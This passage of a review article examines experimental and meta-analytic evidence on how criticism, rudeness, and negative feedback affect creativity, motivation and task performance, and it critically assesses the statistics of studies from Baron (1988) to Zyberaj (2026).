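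The result for peers is harder to reconcile with the group experiments. Members of brainstorming groups are usually peers, yet permission to criticize raised creativity in Curhan's cooperative groups, and groups that Nemeth and her colleagues told to criticize did not produce significantly fewer ideas. Rivalry may explain part of the difference. Kim and Kim suggest that people would accept peer criticism more readily if it did not remind them that they were competing, which fits Curhan's finding that criticism did harm in competitive groups. The results may also differ because Kim and Kim studied people who had received negative feedback, while members of the brainstorming groups may not have received any.

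They advise supervisors to give negative feedback only after a creative task is complete, which is close to Osborn's advice, applied to criticism from supervisors. The evidence for this timing is indirect, since the main finding concerns who gives the criticism, not when. They also suggest that peers compare a colleague's work with that colleague's earlier work instead of with other people's.

### Criticizing the work or the person

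In *The effect of negative feedback hierarchy on creativity* (2025), Liu, Zhao and Pang compared negative feedback about the task with negative feedback about the person in three experiments with 264 university students.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 95 students to negative task feedback, negative personal feedback or no feedback. They measured the students' mood and creativity before and after. In the second, 72 students received one of the two kinds of negative feedback, and the researchers also measured how much the students changed their approach to the task.

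Students who received task-focused criticism came up with more uses for everyday objects, and more original ones, than students who received personal criticism. Their good mood declined less, and they changed their approach more. Changes in approach statistically accounted for the whole difference in creativity, and mood accounted for part of it. This fits Kim and Kim's two pathways, although here the content of the criticism determined which one people took.

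The comparison between criticism of the task and personal criticism is sound because the researchers randomly assigned students to receive one or the other. The evidence about mood and strategy is weaker because the researchers measured these instead of assigning them. Students who were having a good session may have had more ideas, changed their approach more often and felt better, all for the same reason. The comparison also doesn't show whether criticizing the task is better than saying nothing, which a manager deciding whether to comment needs to know.

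The third experiment tested remedies. All 97 students received personal negative feedback. One group practiced cognitive reappraisal, which means reinterpreting an unpleasant event to feel differently about it. Another group received help in changing strategy, and a third received both. Help with strategy increased the number of solutions to realistic problems more than reappraisal did. The combination produced the largest gains in the number of answers on both kinds of task and in the variety of solutions to the realistic problems.

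The researchers conclude that such support reduces the harm done by personal criticism. But every group received some remedy, so part of the improvement may have come from practice or from a few minutes' recovery. The differences between the groups are better evidence, and suggest that comforting someone helps less than both comforting them and helping them find another way to do the work.

### Confidence after a bad verdict

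In another 2025 experiment, Liu and colleagues gave every participant the same prewritten verdict. They examined two traits that might explain why the same criticism can affect people differently: creative self-efficacy (confidence in one's own creative ability) and the belief that creativity can grow with effort.

The students first spent two minutes listing unusual uses for each of two everyday objects, and five minutes on a practical problem, such as what to do about classmates who keep interrupting a lesson. During a five-minute break, an anonymous evaluator supposedly reviewed their answers. Each student then entered a personal number to see the feedback and did a second set of tasks. The researchers excluded the five of 122 students who realized that the feedback was fake.

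Average scores fell by only 0.02 in the researchers' standardized units on two of the six measures, and rose by 0.05 to 0.30 on the other four. Practice may have hidden some harm, but the message did not cause a large drop.

On the practical problem, confidence was associated with a larger increase in the number of solutions among students with a weaker belief in growth, but among those with a stronger belief it tended to be associated with a gain in originality. Liu and colleagues suggest that confident people who see talent as fixed respond to negative feedback by trying to prove themselves with more solutions, while those who think they can improve try to produce better ones.

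The evidence for this explanation is weak. The gain in originality among believers in growth was not quite significant on its own (p = .06), although the difference between believers and nonbelievers was. The "low" believers typically scored about 15.4 on a scale from 5 to 25, which is close to neutral, so they did not really see talent as fixed. The researchers meant to measure belief in fixed talent directly, but that part of the questionnaire was too unreliable to use. Neither trait was related to changes in the lists of unusual uses.

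Outside the laboratory, weak work attracts more criticism, so people who receive a lot of it would probably do worse later even if criticism had no effect. Researchers avoid this problem by inventing feedback and either sending everyone the same message or assigning messages at random. But an invented message contains nothing to act on, so these experiments probably make criticism look worse than it is when the critic knows the subject.

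The short sessions may have a similar effect. This one took about 25 minutes, so the students answered new questions soon after the verdict. A writer who gets a bad review can be angry for two days and then spend a month revising. On the other hand, the students had spent only a few minutes on their answers and lost nothing by failing. Someone whose job or reputation depends on a project may be hurt far more, and for longer.

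### Steering people away from obvious ideas

Feedback on each idea can be much shorter and still be useful. In *How minimal executive feedback influences creative idea generation*, Ezzat, Camarda and colleagues (2017) asked 60 students in Paris how to drop a hen's egg from ten meters without breaking it. Each student sat alone at a computer and typed ideas into a chat for ten minutes, and the experimenter replied to each idea.

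People tend to get stuck on familiar solutions to this problem, and psychologists call this fixation. In a collection of answers from five years of earlier studies, 81 percent involved cushioning the landing, slowing the fall or protecting the egg. Less common answers included training an eagle to carry the egg down and freezing the egg beforehand.

The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups of 20. In one group, the experimenter replied "search for another path" to a common idea and "continue in this path" to an uncommon one. In another, the experimenter reversed the replies, which encouraged common ideas. The third group received only confirmation that their ideas had arrived.

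| Feedback | Common ideas | Uncommon ideas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering away from common ideas | 5.15 | 6.75 | 11.90 |
| Confirmation only | 6.75 | 4.70 | 11.45 |
| Steering toward common ideas | 7.85 | 2.75 | 10.60 |

The students whom the experimenter steered away from common ideas had well over twice as many uncommon ideas as those steered toward common ones, while the total number of ideas did not differ significantly. The comparisons with the neutral group are less certain, because Ezzat and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. With two-tailed tests, both differences in uncommon ideas would have narrowly missed significance.

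The researchers ran a second experiment with 40 students to test whether "search for another path" had helped simply because students understood it as a request to be more creative. Half received that reply after every idea, and half always received "continue in this path". The two groups did not differ significantly in the number of common or uncommon ideas. The benefit in the first experiment apparently came from the information about which ideas to abandon.

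The second experiment also tested, on a small scale, whether rejection stops people from having ideas. Students told after every suggestion to look elsewhere did not produce significantly fewer ideas than students who were constantly encouraged. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate drop. The feedback was also very mild, since students were never told that an idea was bad, and they had no reason to care much about the egg task.

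Nobody rated whether the ideas would work or how original they were. Replacing the broken egg with an intact one and dropping the egg in zero gravity both counted as uncommon, while a clever new way to cushion the landing counted as common. The experimenters also sorted the ideas during the chat, knowing which kind of feedback each student was supposed to get, and that could have influenced their decisions in doubtful cases.

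The method depends on a critic who can tell an overused approach from a new one. The experimenters could draw on years of earlier answers, but someone reviewing a proposal in a new field cannot. A reviewer who mistakes an unfamiliar approach for a bad one would in effect encourage common ideas, and the students who received feedback of that kind averaged fewer than three uncommon ideas in ten minutes.

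## Experiments on rude and destructive criticism

The harshest criticism students heard in the egg experiment was advice to look elsewhere. Real critics can be contemptuous, and psychologists have studied contempt in two main ways. Some gave people harsh feedback on their work, while others exposed people to an insult unrelated to their work and then gave them a creative task.

### Harsh feedback on people's work

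The psychologist Robert Baron drew the usual distinction between constructive and destructive criticism in *Negative effects of destructive criticism* (1988). Constructive criticism is specific and considerate, and it doesn't blame a poor result on the person's own failings. Destructive criticism breaks these principles. Baron's destructive critic was not impressed, thought the whole thing needed fixing, and suspected that the recipient had hardly tried or perhaps lacked talent.

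In Baron's first experiment, 83 undergraduates received either destructive or kinder criticism. Those who received destructive criticism felt angrier and more tense, and expected to resist the critic more in future disagreements. The second experiment, with 106 undergraduates, added a group that received no feedback. Students who had received destructive criticism set themselves lower goals on two further tasks, and felt less confident about them, than students who had received kinder criticism or no feedback.

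However, goals and confidence are measures of motivation, not creativity, and these results don't show whether people who aim lower also have fewer ideas. Baron's destructive message was also harsh, vague and personal, so it is unclear which of these caused the harm. The experiments by Liu, Zhao and Pang suggest that blaming the person matters. Vagueness could also do harm, because someone who hears that everything needs fixing doesn't know where to start.

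Surveys suggest that such criticism is a problem at work. Baron asked 108 employees of a food-processing company to rate 14 possible causes of conflict, and they rated poor use of criticism above competition over resources and disputes over jurisdiction. *When Feedback Crosses the Line* (Zhao, Dunkailo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 402 full-time employees in the United States and linked judgment without guidance, attacks on character and public shaming to lasting emotional damage, worse performance and higher turnover. But these surveys rely on people's own accounts, and someone who left a job in anger may exaggerate what the boss did.

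### Insults before a creative task

In Porath and Erez's *Does Rudeness Really Matter?* (2007), participants had ten minutes to solve ten anagrams and five minutes to list uses for a brick. Raters who didn't know which participants had been exposed to rudeness scored the uses for creativity on a seven-point scale.

In the first experiment, an actor arrived late and the experimenter sent him away. With some participants, the experimenter then remarked in a low voice that students at this university were always late and unprofessional. In the second, participants went to the wrong room because they had missed a small sign on the door. The woman inside either gave them directions politely or first asked, "Can't you read?" and told them she was a busy professor, not a secretary. In the third, participants only imagined one of these incidents and wrote a short story about it.

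In the table, the first number in each cell is the average without rudeness and the second is the average with it.

| Rudeness | Participants | Anagrams solved | Uses for a brick | Rated creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter insults students in general | 98 | 5.0, 3.8 | 11.8, 8.5 | 2.7, 2.1 |
| Stranger insults the participant | 82 | 5.2, 3.2 | 11.0, 7.0 | 3.0, 2.3 |
| Participant imagines an insult | 98 | 6.0, 4.5 | 10.5, 8.4 | 3.5, 3.0 |

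All nine differences were significant. Rudeness reduced the number of uses by 20 to 37 percent (d from about 0.5 to 1.2) and lowered the creativity ratings (d from 0.4 to 0.5).

Porath and Erez (2011) give larger losses in a later summary, *How rudeness takes its toll*. They write that people whom the stranger insulted did 61 percent worse on the anagrams and had less than half as many ideas for the brick. By the 2007 figures, the insulted people solved 38 percent fewer anagrams and had 37 percent fewer ideas. The other group solved 61 percent more anagrams than the insulted group, which is where the 61 percent comes from.

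The loss of creativity is also less clear than the loss of ideas. People who listed more uses got higher creativity ratings (r between .34 and .47), so a shorter list could lower the rating by itself. In a rough check using the correlations in the 2007 paper, holding the number of uses constant shrinks the correlation between rudeness and rated creativity to −.16, 0 and −.12 in the three experiments, and none of these is significant. Rudeness clearly made people list fewer uses, but there is little evidence that it made their ideas less creative in any other way.

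Porath and Erez think that rudeness distracts people, who keep thinking about the incident instead of the task. In the third experiment, participants memorized 15 pairs of words before imagining the incident and tried to recall them at the end. Those who had imagined rudeness recalled an average of 11 pairs, and the others recalled 13. Recall statistically accounted for much of the difference in anagrams, number of uses and flexibility, but not in creativity.

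But participants may have recalled fewer words because they had stopped trying. Porath and Erez argue against this explanation because the rude stranger seemed unconnected with the experiment, so participants had no reason to punish the experimenter. Participants' reported desire for revenge didn't explain their worse performance either. Yet when the experimenter, who hadn't insulted anyone, dropped some books, only 24 percent of the insulted participants helped pick them up, compared with 73 percent of the others. The insulted participants may also have put less effort into his anagrams.

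None of the insults concerned anyone's ideas, so these experiments test hostility without the useful information that a harsh review may contain. They suggest that a rude tone can do harm even when the objection is sound, but they can't show whether the objection would help enough to outweigh that harm.

### Seeing someone else insulted

Criticism in a meeting or an online forum could also harm the people who witness it. Porath and Erez (2009), in *Overlooked but not untouched*, tested this in three further experiments with 222 students, according to the University of Florida's *Rude work behavior hurts job performance of observers as well as victims* (2009). In one experiment, participants saw the experimenter call a student irresponsible and unfit for a job in the real world after he arrived seven minutes late and apologized. In another, a student berated someone for filling out a form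 too slowly.

Witnesses solved about 20 percent fewer anagrams and had nearly 30 percent fewer ideas than people who saw no rudeness, according to the 2011 summary. If Porath and Erez calculated these percentages the way they calculated the 61 percent, the real losses were about 17 and 23 percent. In the third experiment, witnesses who were competing with the victim for something scarce felt less upset and did less badly on the anagrams, but they still had fewer and less creative ideas for the brick.

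Negative mood helped to explain the losses among witnesses, but not among victims in the 2007 experiments. In two of those three experiments, rudeness didn't worsen people's reported mood. The same two researchers ran both sets of experiments, using nearly the same tasks.

### Attempts to repeat the findings

*The Decline in Task Performance After Witnessing Rudeness* (Gilam, Horing and colleagues, 2020) is the best independent test of the effect on creativity, but it is small, with 112 participants. They watched a short video online, either a real recording of a person cursing a nurse in a waiting room or a television scene of new neighbors politely introducing themselves. They then had five minutes to solve ten anagrams and one minute to list uses for a brick.

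| | Polite video | Rude video |
|---|---|---|
| Anagrams solved | 6.15 | 5.05 |
| Uses for a brick | 4.70 | 4.35 |
| Rated creativity | 3.19 | 2.98 |
| Rated flexibility | 3.27 | 3.13 |

Anagram performance was again worse (d ≈ 0.55). The three differences on the brick task were all in the same direction, but they were small (d below 0.2) and not significant. With 112 people, the experiment was too small to rule out a loss of creativity as large as the one in 2007. A video of strangers is also a weaker provocation than an insult in person, and one minute gives people little time to think of unusual ideas.

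Other experiments have tested whether rudeness impairs thinking in general, with mixed results. Goldman (2025), in *Rethinking Rudeness*, asked 411 working adults to imagine that a colleague had sent them either a rude or a neutral e-mail. They then tried to remember words while checking simple sums. Goldman had given them a similar test a week earlier so she could account for differences in ability, which earlier experimenters had not done. People rated the rude e-mail as far ruder, but it didn't affect their scores.

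Goldman's review of earlier work includes mixed results. McCarthy and colleagues (2020) found that rudeness impaired performance among 254 students, while Scisco and colleagues (2019) found no significant effect among 232 students who did the same anagram and memory tasks. In a simulated operation, 67 trainee anesthesiologists did worse when the surgeon was rude. Goldman points out that many of the experiments that found an effect were small, and that journals may have been less willing to publish those that didn't. Her own test was also limited, because participants had little reason to brood about an imaginary colleague and the timed memory task left them hardly any time to do so.

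Rudeness probably impairs performance in some situations, but the large losses reported in 2007 are a poor guide to its usual effect. The evidence about creativity is even more limited.

### Anger and malicious ideas

Rude criticism may make people angry, and experiments suggest that anger makes people more creative. Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between anger and creative performance*, combined 115 results from 2,413 people and found that anger was associated with better creative performance (r = .18, equivalent to a d of about 0.37).

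The association was stronger for malevolent creativity, or thinking of original ways to harm others. Someone furious with a colleague may have inventive ideas for revenge but no better ideas for a project. Similarly, in the experiments on witnesses, people who had seen rudeness thought of fewer uses for a brick overall, but more of those uses were violent, such as smashing the experimenter's face. Such an idea would score as highly original if originality were measured by rarity.

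The association between anger and creativity was stronger when researchers made people angry by having them imagine something. Hearing that one's own work is bad is different because it can also cause shame or doubt about one's ability. The meta-analysis therefore gives no reason to provoke people in the hope of better ideas, although it is evidence against the assumption that anger always suppresses them.

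In *Can expressions of anger enhance creativity?* (Van Kleef, Anastasopoulou and Nijstad, 2010), participants generated ideas and then received feedback and tips over video from an actor posing as an evaluator. He delivered the same content either angrily or neutrally. The participants then did a second creative task.

The effect depended on epistemic motivation, the desire to understand a situation accurately. Angry feedback led people with strong epistemic motivation to produce more ideas, and more original and varied ones, than neutral feedback did, but it made people with weak epistemic motivation less creative. Van Kleef and colleagues suggest that the first group took the anger as a sign that they needed to work harder, while the second group lost interest. This is some of the most relevant evidence on harsh tone, because the criticism concerned people's ideas and the researchers then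 measured creativity. But the evaluator didn't insult anyone and, unlike Baron's destructive criticism, the feedback included tips people could act on.

### Exclusion in the laboratory and at work

People can also show contempt by excluding someone. Zhang, Lin and Sun (2025), in *Meta-analysis of the relationship between social exclusion and creativity*, found that exclusion was associated with higher creativity in laboratory experiments (r = .23) but lower creativity in questionnaire studies of exclusion at work (r = −.35).

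The laboratory figure rests on only four results, from a total of 390 people. Three come from one paper by Kim, Vincent and Goncalo (2013), who argued that rejection helps people who think of themselves as independent of others. The largest of those three correlations (.52) came from 40 people, and the other two (.14 and .17) would not be significant on their own.

The laboratory and workplace studies measured creativity differently, so comparing them doesn't establish that a brief rejection stimulates people and a long one wears them down, though that may be true. All four laboratory results came from tests of creative thinking, while all 35 workplace results came from measures of creative behavior or creative potential. An excluded employee might think as creatively as ever but have nobody to help carry out an idea. The workplace results are also correlations, which could arise because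 colleagues excluded people who contributed little or because unhappy employees answered every question negatively.

In four of the workplace studies, managers rejected their employees' ideas, which is closer to criticism than leaving someone out of lunch. The correlations between rejection and creativity in these studies range from −.50 to .22. Because the results vary so much, the average is a poor guide to what happens when a particular manager rejects a particular idea.

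### Who is hurt most?

Van Kleef's results suggest that people who care little about understanding the situation suffer most from an angry critic. Empathy may matter among witnesses. Gilam and colleagues measured how strongly participants tend to share other people's emotions. More empathic participants had fewer, less creative and less varied ideas for the brick if they had seen the nurse being cursed, but empathy made no difference among those who had seen the polite neighbors. These differences in empathy could explain why the average loss was so small, but the three scores came from a single one-minute task and were closely related, so they amount to one finding.

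Experience may also change what people want from a critic. Finkelstein and Fishbach (2012), in *Tell Me What I Did Wrong*, compared novices and experts in several areas. Students in beginners' French classes were more interested in a teacher who would point out their strengths, while advanced students preferred one who would point out their mistakes. In an experiment on environmental behavior, praise was better at getting novices to contribute to the cause, while criticism worked better on people already active in it.

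The researchers' explanation is that novices and experts use feedback to answer different questions. Novices want to know whether the activity is worth pursuing, and criticism suggests that it may not be. Experts are already committed and want to know where to improve. Another possible explanation for the French students' results is that those who couldn't stand correction may have dropped out before the advanced class, in which case experience would not have made anyone more tolerant of criticism.

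Finkelstein and Fishbach measured what feedback people sought and how much effort they made afterwards, not creativity. Their results are a reason to be careful when criticizing newcomers, who may give up before they have time to produce anything good. The results don't show that criticism, especially insulting criticism, improves experts' ideas.

### Criticism with high standards

In *The Mentor's Dilemma*, Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) tested an alternative to softening criticism with praise. Black and white students at Stanford University wrote a letter about a favorite teacher and attached their photograph, so they knew the reviewer could see their race. All received substantial criticism, some with nothing added, some with general praise, and others with a statement that the reviewer was applying high standards and believed they could meet them.

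With criticism alone, Black students suspected more bias than white students did and were less motivated to revise their letters. Adding praise helped only partly. Combining high standards with assurance, which researchers call "wise feedback", largely removed the difference in motivation. It addresses the doubt criticism leaves about whether the critic has a low opinion of the work or of the person.

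Yeager and colleagues (2014) tested the idea in schools in *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust*. Teachers wrote critical comments on the essays of 44 seventh-grade students, half of them Black and half white. The researchers attached one of two notes to each essay. One note said that the teacher had very high expectations and knew the student could reach them. The other said only that the comments were feedback on the paper. The note about high expectations raised the share who revised their essays from 17 to 72 percent among Black students and from 62 to 87 percent among white students.

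These figures are very imprecise because each group had only about 11 students. For the Black students, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 90 percentage points. In a second experiment, every student had to revise, and the note about high expectations improved the final drafts, again mainly among Black students. This suggests that the note improved students' work as well as their willingness to revise. But the teachers were grading school essays, and neither this study nor the one at Stanford measured the number or originality of people's ideas.

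The effect may also depend on whether the recipient has a reason for distrust. A researcher who already knows that a colleague respects her may gain little from hearing it again, and recipients will soon learn nothing from an assurance that a critic attaches to every review. Still, the teachers in Yeager's experiments did not have to withhold or soften objections. They wrote their comments before the researchers added the notes, so both groups of students received the same kind of criticism.

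## Meta-analyses of feedback and performance

Many experiments on criticism are small and their results often differ, so pooled results are useful. The largest meta-analyses relevant to criticism concern performance in general rather than creativity. They cover feedback interventions, meaning information that an outside agent deliberately gives someone about their task performance. Feedback is negative if it puts the performance below some standard and positive if it puts it above. Negative feedback therefore includes both a harsh review and a test score of three out of ten.

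The best-known analysis, Kluger and DeNisi's *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), did not find that criticism does harm, though people sometimes take it as evidence of this.

### The belief that feedback always works

Kluger and DeNisi's short 1998 article *Feedback Interventions* traces the history of the idea they were testing. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Edward Thorndike treated positive feedback as a reward and negative feedback as a punishment. He expected both to improve performance, because rewards strengthen correct behavior and punishments discourage mistakes.

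In an influential 1956 review of 50 years of research, Ammons concluded that knowing one's results increases both learning and motivation. But Ammons passed over contrary evidence. For example, Pressey had tested a mechanical device that immediately showed students whether their multiple-choice answers were correct. It improved learning in most cases but reduced it in others, such as Russian vocabulary, and Ammons mentioned only the improvement. He also treated the fact that people often like feedback as evidence that it improves their performance.

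The belief that feedback improves performance lasted for decades. As late as 1988, Pritchard and colleagues called it one of the most accepted principles in psychology.

### More than a third of the effects were negative

Kluger and DeNisi screened about 3,000 papers and found 131 they could use. These papers contained 607 comparisons between people who received feedback and people who didn't. On average, feedback improved performance by d = 0.41, which is between a small and a medium effect. But in more than 38 percent of the comparisons, the people who received feedback did worse.

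Some of these negative results must be due to luck. Even if feedback always helped, a small experiment could by chance put the better performers in the group without feedback. But this kind of luck, called sampling error, would produce only about 0.09 of the total variance in the effects (the square of their standard deviation), which was 0.97.

More than 230 of the 607 results were negative, more than sampling error alone would produce. If feedback had the same true effect of 0.41 everywhere, the results would have a standard deviation of √0.09 = 0.30, and zero would lie 0.41 / 0.30 = 1.37 standard deviations below the average. In a bell curve, about 9 percent of results, or roughly 50 of the 607, would then be negative.

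If the true effects also vary, their variance is the total variance minus the sampling variance, 0.97 − 0.09 = 0.88, and their standard deviation is √0.88 = 0.94. Zero is then only 0.41 / 0.94 = 0.44 standard deviations below the average, so about 33 percent of the true effects are negative. About a quarter are worse than −0.2, and about a third are better than 0.8. Seriously harmful feedback and very helpful feedback are both common, so the average is a poor guide to the effect in any particular case.

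The bell curve is only an approximation. With both sources of variation included, it predicts negative results in about 34 percent of comparisons, somewhat fewer than the 38 percent observed. A few very large positive effects may have pulled up the average. Each paper also contributed more than four comparisons on average, so one unusual experiment could add several negative results. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the difference between 9 and 38 percent.

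### Where feedback directs attention

Kluger and DeNisi proposed feedback intervention theory to explain why the effects vary so much. They assumed that people compare feedback with a goal or standard and try to close any gap. Because attention is limited, people act only on the gaps they are paying attention to. Feedback affects performance by changing what they pay attention to. Kim and Kim later applied the theory to creativity.

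Attention can go to the details of the task, the effort it requires, or the self. The theory predicts that feedback helps less as attention moves from the task toward the self. Worrying about oneself uses mental capacity that the task needs and causes emotions that can get in the way.

Simple tasks may be an exception because they need little thought. Psychologists have found that an audience tends to improve performance on easy tasks and worsen it on hard ones, and Kluger and DeNisi expect attention to the self to have a similar effect.

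They tested the theory by comparing the average effect of feedback in studies with different features.

| Feature | Average d if present or high | Average d if absent or low |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback discourages the person | −0.14 | 0.33 |
| Feedback contains praise | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Feedback gives the correct solution | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Threat to self-esteem | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Complexity of the task | 0.03 | 0.55 |

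Consistent with the theory, feedback helped less when it drew attention to the self through discouragement, praise or threats to self-esteem, and more when it drew attention to the details of the task by including the correct solution. Only discouraging feedback, which includes the kind of destructive criticism that Baron studied, lowered performance on average compared with no feedback. The other unfavorable conditions removed most of the benefit.

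This evidence is indirect because it comes from comparisons between studies. For instance, researchers who chose complex tasks may also have given more threatening feedback, which would make it hard to tell whether the complexity or the threat mattered. The averages also don't measure what people were thinking about. Liu, Zhao and Pang's randomized comparison of task and personal criticism is a cleaner test on creative tasks.

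### Why the harm can't simply be due to criticism

Kluger and DeNisi found no evidence that feedback about failure differed from feedback about success in its average effect on performance, so their results don't support attributing the negative effects to negative feedback and the positive effects to praise. Praise weakened the benefit of feedback almost as much as a threat to self-esteem did.

This is consistent with the result for discouraging feedback, because feedback can be negative without being discouraging. The sign of the feedback depends on how the performance compares with the standard, while discouragement depends on what the message suggests about the person's chances. Someone who learns that 6 of her 20 answers are wrong knows that she has fallen short, but nothing in the message suggests that she will fail again.

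Kluger and DeNisi think whether feedback is positive or negative has no simple effect on performance because people react to feedback in two ways at once. One reaction depends on direction. The further people are above the standard, the better they feel and the more they think about things other than the task. The other depends only on distance. A result far from the standard, whether above or below, makes people more aroused and more focused on the task. Negative feedback can therefore feel unpleasant and still increase attention to the task.

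They add that pleasant feelings may help creativity while arousal may harm it. If so, very negative feedback would hurt creativity in both ways, and high praise would have mixed effects. They raise this only as a possibility, and their analysis provides little evidence about it because few of the tasks were creative. Most tasks have a clear standard of performance, such as the number of correct answers, but there is no such standard for suggesting ways to reduce traffic, and a critic can't simply supply the correct solution.

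The result for complex tasks may be the most relevant to creative work, which is usually complex. The average effect of feedback on these tasks was close to zero, but that could be because some feedback helped and some did harm. Feedback also helped more when people were already familiar with the task, which Kluger and DeNisi call ironic because people who are unfamiliar with a task probably need feedback most.

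All the effects compare feedback with no feedback, so they don't directly show whether pointing out a flaw works better than praising a strength.

Kluger and DeNisi advise giving feedback only together with goals, because a goal set beforehand should keep attention on the task. In their analysis, goal setting increased the benefit of feedback. They also recommend that organizations test whether their feedback programs work, which is reasonable because about a third of the true effects may be negative.

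### Feedback that explains the mistake

In a much larger analysis of feedback in education, *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) combined 994 effects from 435 studies with about 61,000 participants. The average effect on learning was d = 0.55, but fell to 0.48 after they removed 35 extreme values. Some of these values came from an earlier review of music as a reward, which included two implausibly large effects, both above 10.

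Only 17 percent of the effects in the newer analysis were negative, less than half the share in Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 analysis. This may be because feedback is more useful in classrooms than elsewhere, but the types of study also differ. Kluger and DeNisi used only comparisons with people who received no feedback, whereas about a quarter of the effects in the newer analysis came from studies that tested the same students before and after feedback. Such studies tend to exaggerate the benefit because students usually improve over time even without feedback. The average effect was 0.63 in these studies and 0.42 in studies with a control group.

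The second figure is almost identical to Kluger and DeNisi's 0.41, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Wisniewski and colleagues took their studies from 32 earlier meta-analyses, including Kluger and DeNisi's from 1996. Half of their effects come from studies published by 1985. The true average may also be somewhat lower than the published one. Effects averaged 0.49 in journal articles but 0.36 in dissertations, probably because journals are less likely to publish disappointing results.

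What the feedback contained made a large difference:

- Rewards and punishments, which tell students little beyond whether they did well, averaged 0.24.
- Corrective feedback, which typically tells students whether an answer is right and what the correct answer is, averaged 0.46.
- High-information feedback, which also helps students monitor and manage their own learning, averaged 0.99.

Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that students benefit most when they learn why they made a mistake and how to avoid it next time. This supports distinguishing objections that give reasons from bare verdicts. However, the average effect of 0.99 for the most informative feedback is based on only 42 effects, and such feedback may come with more teaching, which would help students even if nobody assessed their work.

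Feedback improved motivation less (effect size 0.33) than it improved knowledge and thinking (0.51). About a fifth of the effects on motivation were negative, and 86 percent of the interventions that produced these negative effects were uninformative rewards or punishments. Since these included rewards, the problem is uninformative feedback rather than criticism specifically.

Feedback from other students had an average effect of 0.85, although only eight studies examined it. In Kim and Kim's experiments, however, negative feedback from peers reduced creativity. The two results are compatible because a classmate who explains how to solve an equation is mostly providing knowledge, which a colleague who dislikes a design may be unable to offer. Classmates' feedback also wasn't necessarily negative.

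Because none of these categories separates criticism from praise, the analysis can show that information helps, but not whether information about faults helps more than information about strengths.

### Interest and confidence after a bad result

Fong, Patall and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Negative Feedback on Intrinsic Motivation*, combined 78 studies in which researchers randomly assigned people to receive negative feedback or something else. The feedback was always invented. The researchers measured intrinsic motivation by asking people how interesting the task was or by seeing how long they continued with it when they no longer had to.

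If actual criticism weakens interest in the way Amabile thinks expected judgment does, people should show less intrinsic motivation after negative feedback.

The table gives the average difference between people who received negative feedback and each comparison group. The measure is Hedges' g, which is nearly the same as d.

| Outcome | Compared with neutral or no feedback | Compared with positive feedback |
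|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic motivation | −0.06 | −0.36 |
| Feeling of competence | −0.51 | −1.00 |

People were less interested after negative feedback than after praise, but not significantly less than people who received neutral feedback or none. The margin of error for the second comparison runs from −0.26 to 0.15, so a large average loss of interest is unlikely. These results suggest that much of the difference between praise and criticism arises because praise increases interest.

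Negative feedback may well make people feel less competent. The average drop in perceived competence compared with neutral or no feedback was sizable, but the estimate comes from only eight samples and isn't quite statistically significant. People can feel worse about their ability and still find a task interesting, at least during an experiment.

The finding of "no effect on interest" is not settled. Three of the studies measured interest before and after the feedback. Interest fell after negative feedback (g = −0.44) and didn't change significantly after neutral feedback or no feedback. Three studies are not many, but they tracked changes in the same people.

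The other reason is an odd difference between published and unpublished work. In the 15 published samples, people who received negative feedback were on average more interested than those who received neutral feedback or none (0.23). In the 30 unpublished samples, they were less interested (−0.24). Fong and colleagues' text and table are inconsistent about whether this difference is significant after allowing for variation between studies. But someone who read only the journals would get a more favorable impression of criticism than someone who also read the dissertations.

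Fong and colleagues conclude that negative feedback seems less demotivating under three conditions: it includes instructions for improving, it compares people with an objective standard rather than with one another, and it is given in person. The evidence for the first two depends on a fixed-effects model, which assumes that all the studies estimate the same effect. The studies clearly varied, so a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies, is more appropriate. Under that model, neither condition made a significant difference.

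The choice of model can reverse a result. Negative feedback with instructions led to more interest than positive feedback under the fixed-effects model (0.23), but to less under the random-effects model (−0.23), where the difference was not significant. Both estimates used only six samples. The evidence that informative feedback improves learning is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it protects interest.

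The evidence for the third condition is stronger. Compared with neutral or no feedback, negative feedback from a person in the room had no effect on interest (0.01), while negative feedback in writing, on a screen or in a recording reduced it (−0.49). The difference was significant under both models, although only eight samples used these indirect methods. Fong and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a private message avoids the embarrassment of failing in front of someone. Perhaps a critic who is present can soften the message with tone and expression. In the comparison with praise, however, the method of delivery made no significant difference.

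### Which feedback people accept

Criticism can improve a piece of work only if the author takes the criticism seriously. *Examining the relationship between supervisory feedback characteristics and employee feedback processing* (Zyberaj, 2026) combined 24 studies on how employees respond to feedback from supervisors. Characteristics such as the supervisor's credibility and the quality of the feedback correlated with favorable responses (average r = 0.36).

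Here a favorable response means that employees thought the feedback was accurate or fair, accepted it, or wanted or intended to act on it. The analysis didn't cover whether their work improved afterwards.

One of the studies, a survey of 128 American bank employees by Kinicki and colleagues (2004), reports correlations that show why these responses need to be treated separately.

| Employees' response | More positive feedback | More credible supervisor |
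|---|---|---|
| Thought the feedback was accurate | .50 | .36 |
| Accepted it | .26 | .50 |
| Wanted to respond | .16 | .31 |
| Intended to respond | .16 | .39 |

Employees were much more likely to consider feedback accurate if it was positive, but the feedback's sign (positive or negative) had only a weak, nonsignificant relationship with their intention to act on it. The supervisor's credibility was more closely related to that intention. This agrees with Kluger and DeNisi's finding that sign is a poor predictor of feedback's effects. It also suggests that critics should not judge their comments by how readily people agree with them.

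Most studies in the meta-analysis relied on questionnaires, so employees who like their boss may have answered every question favorably. In the largest study, trust in the supervisor and the perceived fairness of feedback correlated at .81, so the two questions may have measured nearly the same attitude.

That study, a survey of US federal employees by Ryu and Hong (2020), also supplies almost all the participants. Zyberaj gives the total for all 24 studies as 595,950 but lists 598,003 people for this survey alone, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. Either way, the total is a poor measure of how much evidence there is, since the other studies averaged about 250 participants.

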